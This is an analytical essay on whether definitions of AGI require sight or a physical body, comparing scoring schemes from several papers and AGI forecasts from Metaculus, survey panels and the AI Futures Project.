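Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a new scale. A "Competent AGI" on this scale does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. In September 2023 they placed the leading chatbots one level below Competent. They hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

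Some definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks on the grounds that most definitions concern cognitive tasks and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind. Neither point shows that physical skill lies outside general intelligence, and a definition that drops whatever machines do badly is easier to meet. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the exclusion "unexplained", since physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than cognitive ones, and treats it as a value judgment that favors mental over physical work. A better defense is that people don't consider a paralyzed person less intelligent for being unable to move.

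Reading an X-ray is a non-physical task, so sight counts on this scale. But a Competent AGI only has to manage *most* such tasks. A text-only system could qualify while failing every task that involves a picture, as long as those tasks are a minority.

Other definitions require more than text. Morris and colleagues review one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that consists of five tests. Three need only text: understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The other two are understanding a movie, which requires sight and hearing, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a body. *Physical AI* (2026) requires its "Physical AGI" to act effectively across tasks, surroundings and robot bodies, and to learn what it lacks without anyone redesigning it for each job.

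### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

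A system that scores 90% on eight abilities and zero on sight and hearing gets

8 × 0.9 × 10% + 2 × 0 × 10% = 72%

That number is a misleading measure of closeness to AGI, partly because no text-only system could reach it in this way. Of the ten points for working memory, only two are for text, while four are for images and video, two for sound, and two for combining kinds of input. A text-only system that scored 90% on everything it could attempt would get at most 63 points for the other seven abilities and 1.8 for working memory, or about 65%. The figure would be lower still, because some of the speed tests need images, sound or a mouse. For the same reason, even a system with full marks wherever text is enough would score below 72%.

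The total also doesn't show which abilities are missing. A very different system, with perfect sight and hearing but no ability to reason or store memories, could also score 72%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% score that could not store long-term memories would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Abilities also depend on one another. They point out that weak visual reasoning makes it harder for AI agents to work with complex software, and that loss does not appear under "visual processing".

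*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ways of adding up the scores that penalize gaps more or less heavily. One family of averages does this with an exponent p:

AGIₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the system without sight or hearing gets 72%. With p = ½ it gets 57.6%. As p approaches zero its score does too, while a system with 72% on every ability keeps 72% throughout.

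The harshest version would give Helen Keller a score near zero, which is absurd. She lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later graduated from Radcliffe College. She learned through touch, which the ten abilities leave out. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the underlying theory of human intelligence has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The original list includes touch, smell and the sense of one's own movement. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", but that doesn't explain why judging a musical rhythm belongs to the mind and judging a texture doesn't.

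*A Definition of AGI* counts seeing and hearing as part of general intelligence, so added senses account for a large part of the recent progress it measures. GPT-4, which was scored as a model without images or sound, got 27%, and GPT-5 got 57%. Of the 30 points gained, four came from visual processing, six from auditory processing and two from working memory for images and mixed input, so 12 came from abilities beyond text. By this measure, a model that gains vision is closer to AGI even if vision doesn't improve its reasoning.

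### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". Whether AGI needs a body under this definition depends on how much of that work is physical. If 60% of valuable work is non-physical, a system without a robot that outperforms people at 90% of that non-physical work would cover 54% of all valuable work and qualify as AGI. If the non-physical share is 50%, the same system would cover only 45% and not qualify.

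Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots in its definition of AGI, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence about a document written three years earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues keep economic value out of their definition, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions too. A text-only coding system might also reach that figure, so the profit definition doesn't establish whether AGI needs vision.

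### A video game and a model car

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has two long-running questions that differ almost entirely in whether the AI system needs a physical body. The one that doesn't require a body is about when a "weakly general" AI system will appear. Among other things, a single system must pass as human in a typed conversation designed to expose machines. According to The Decoder, it must also solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test, from a picture. And it must explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game, which it has to learn from the screen. The rules require visual input, so a text-only model would not qualify, even though it could probably play if someone described each screen to it.

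The harder question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass four tests. According to a copy of the question posted under the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which hostile judges can send text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari. The other two tests require it to score at least 75% on each of a set of written exams in many subjects, and 90% on average, and to solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

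In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the weakly general system was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the general system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

In October 2025 the two medians had been August 2027 and October 2033. In about a year, the median for the system that needs a robot moved almost three years closer, while the other hardly moved, so the gap shrank from about six years to three. The gap may partly reflect the time forecasters allow for robotics, since the written exams are no longer much of an obstacle. But the easier question may also be slow to resolve because somebody has to run those particular tests on one system and announce the result, and developers have little to gain from testing on a 1980s video game. Its median was once January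 2026, which has passed.

Another Metaculus forecast seems at odds with these. Its median is 28 months from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. Added to the median date for weakly general AI, that would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before a general system that can build a model car. Only 357 people had answered that question, against some 1,900 for the general system, and medians from separate questions don't add up neatly. The forecasts may simply be inconsistent, or many forecasters may expect AI to master intellectual work long before physical tasks.

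### Office work and AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 whose definition excludes physical work. The system must be on sale and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The system would need to work with images, although the definition doesn't mention sight, because the occupations include film editing and radiology.

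The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of one half, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

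This milestone requires no robot, yet its forecast date is about 20 years later than that of the Metaculus question that does. Assembling one model car is a narrow physical skill, much narrower than the intellectual ability needed to beat the best tenth of professionals in every office job. The two forecasts also come from different people. So we can infer little about the date from whether a definition requires a body, unless the rest of the definition stays the same.

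The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", uses milestones tied to AI research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) switched to the "Superhuman AI Researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think it will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

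Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4%. Their other methods extend recent trends in the quality of AI's research judgment, in the speed-up that staff report, and in the share of research tasks that AI has taken over at Anthropic. Most of these point to 2027, and the one based on staff reports points to mid-2028. None of the inputs measures how well a model sees or whether it can handle physical objects.

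| Milestone | Sight | Body | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not tested | No | Likely in 2027 |
| AI that automates all white-collar work | Needed for some jobs | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Yes | No | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Yes | Yes | November 2030 |
| 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | Needed for some jobs | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

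The white-collar milestone and the expert panel's milestone cover much the same work, but their dates are more than 20 years apart. Vision and physical abilities can't explain that gap. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development, while the panel's dates allow for little of this speedup. The panel also answered half a year earlier, and its short-term forecasts already look slow. It expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

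Survey forecasts can also shift by decades on wording alone. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* describes a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap makes survey dates weak evidence about whether AGI needs a body.

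### A requirement or a bottleneck

Sight or a body can change the date of AGI in two ways. If the definition includes them, AGI arrives only when the slowest required ability does:

T(AGI) = max(T(text abilities), T(sight), T(body))

If text abilities reach the required level in 2028, sight in 2029 and robot hands in 2033, then AGI arrives in 2028, 2029 or 2033, depending only on which abilities the definition requires. Two people who forecast 2028 and 2033 may therefore expect the same events and differ only in how they define AGI.

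The other possibility is that a system without sight or a body is slower to learn the other abilities. In that case, T(text abilities) comes later for such a system, and every date in the table moves later, even for milestones with no physical test. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks but allow that embodiment might be necessary for the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

People who agree that "AGI needs more than text" can make different forecasts. A roboticist who thinks only that the term should cover physical skill can accept a forecast of an automated AI researcher in 2027 and still put AGI in the 2030s. LeCun's claim that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence is about a limit on capability, so someone who accepts it should doubt that a text-only system could automate research at all.

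There is little direct evidence that a lack of images is a bottleneck. In the experiment that replaced training images with blanks, real images helped somewhat on spatial problems and made almost no difference to general reasoning. Those models were small, though, and the forecasts for 2027 can't settle the question, because they extend the progress of companies whose models already accept images and so would already have removed some of any such bottleneck. It is less clear whether lacking a body is a bottleneck, since no leading model learned mainly by acting in the physical world. Their progress in mathematics and programming shows that it isn't one in those fields, but doesn't show the same for work such as planning a patient's care.

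### Could automated researchers finish the job?

Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can run the whole process of AI research without human input and produce markedly better systems. They say some types of it could arrive before or after AGI. If Recursive AI comes first, that order matters more than how AGI is defined. AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and reading the results, so a system could automate it without good vision or robotic hands. Thousands of copies could then work on perception and robotics, and find better training methods and ways to learn from simulation. On this argument, the quickest way to build an AGI that can see and cook is to automate AI research first, and using computing power on robots today mostly delays that AGI.

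The usual reply is that physical data takes real time to collect. A robot can't push a box faster than the box will slide, however clever its designers are. The size of the effect depends on how much of the work is of this kind. If solving robotics would take T₀ years at today's pace, a fraction f of that time goes on physical steps, and automated researchers do everything else s times faster, the new time is

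T = T₀ × [(1 − f)/s + f]

Take T₀ as ten years and s as 100. With f = 0.3 the work still takes 3.1 years, and nearly all of it is waiting for the physical steps. With f = 0.1 it takes 1.1 years. Making the researchers a thousand times faster instead of a hundred saves less than a month in either case. (These are illustrations, and nobody has measured f.)

Advocates of the text-first route can answer that f isn't fixed. Much data collection can run in parallel. Working 20 hours a day, 10,000 robots would need almost seven years to match the 500 million hours of reading in a language model's training text. A million robots would need 25 days, but factories would have to build them first, and factories also run in real time. Robots may need far less data than that. Larger vision-language models already learn as much from 10 demonstrations as small ones do from 50, and finding such savings is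 the kind of work that automated researchers would do.

Simulation is harder to judge. It can run many times faster than the world, but a simulated plug behaves like a real one only if somebody has measured its friction and stiffness, and small errors in those measurements matter most in the contact tasks where robots now fail. Better simulators would reduce the need for physical data but not remove it. Some physical steps are also hard to split among many robots. A test of whether a machine can look after a frail person for six months without an accident would be more reliable with a thousand machines than with one, but it would still take six months.
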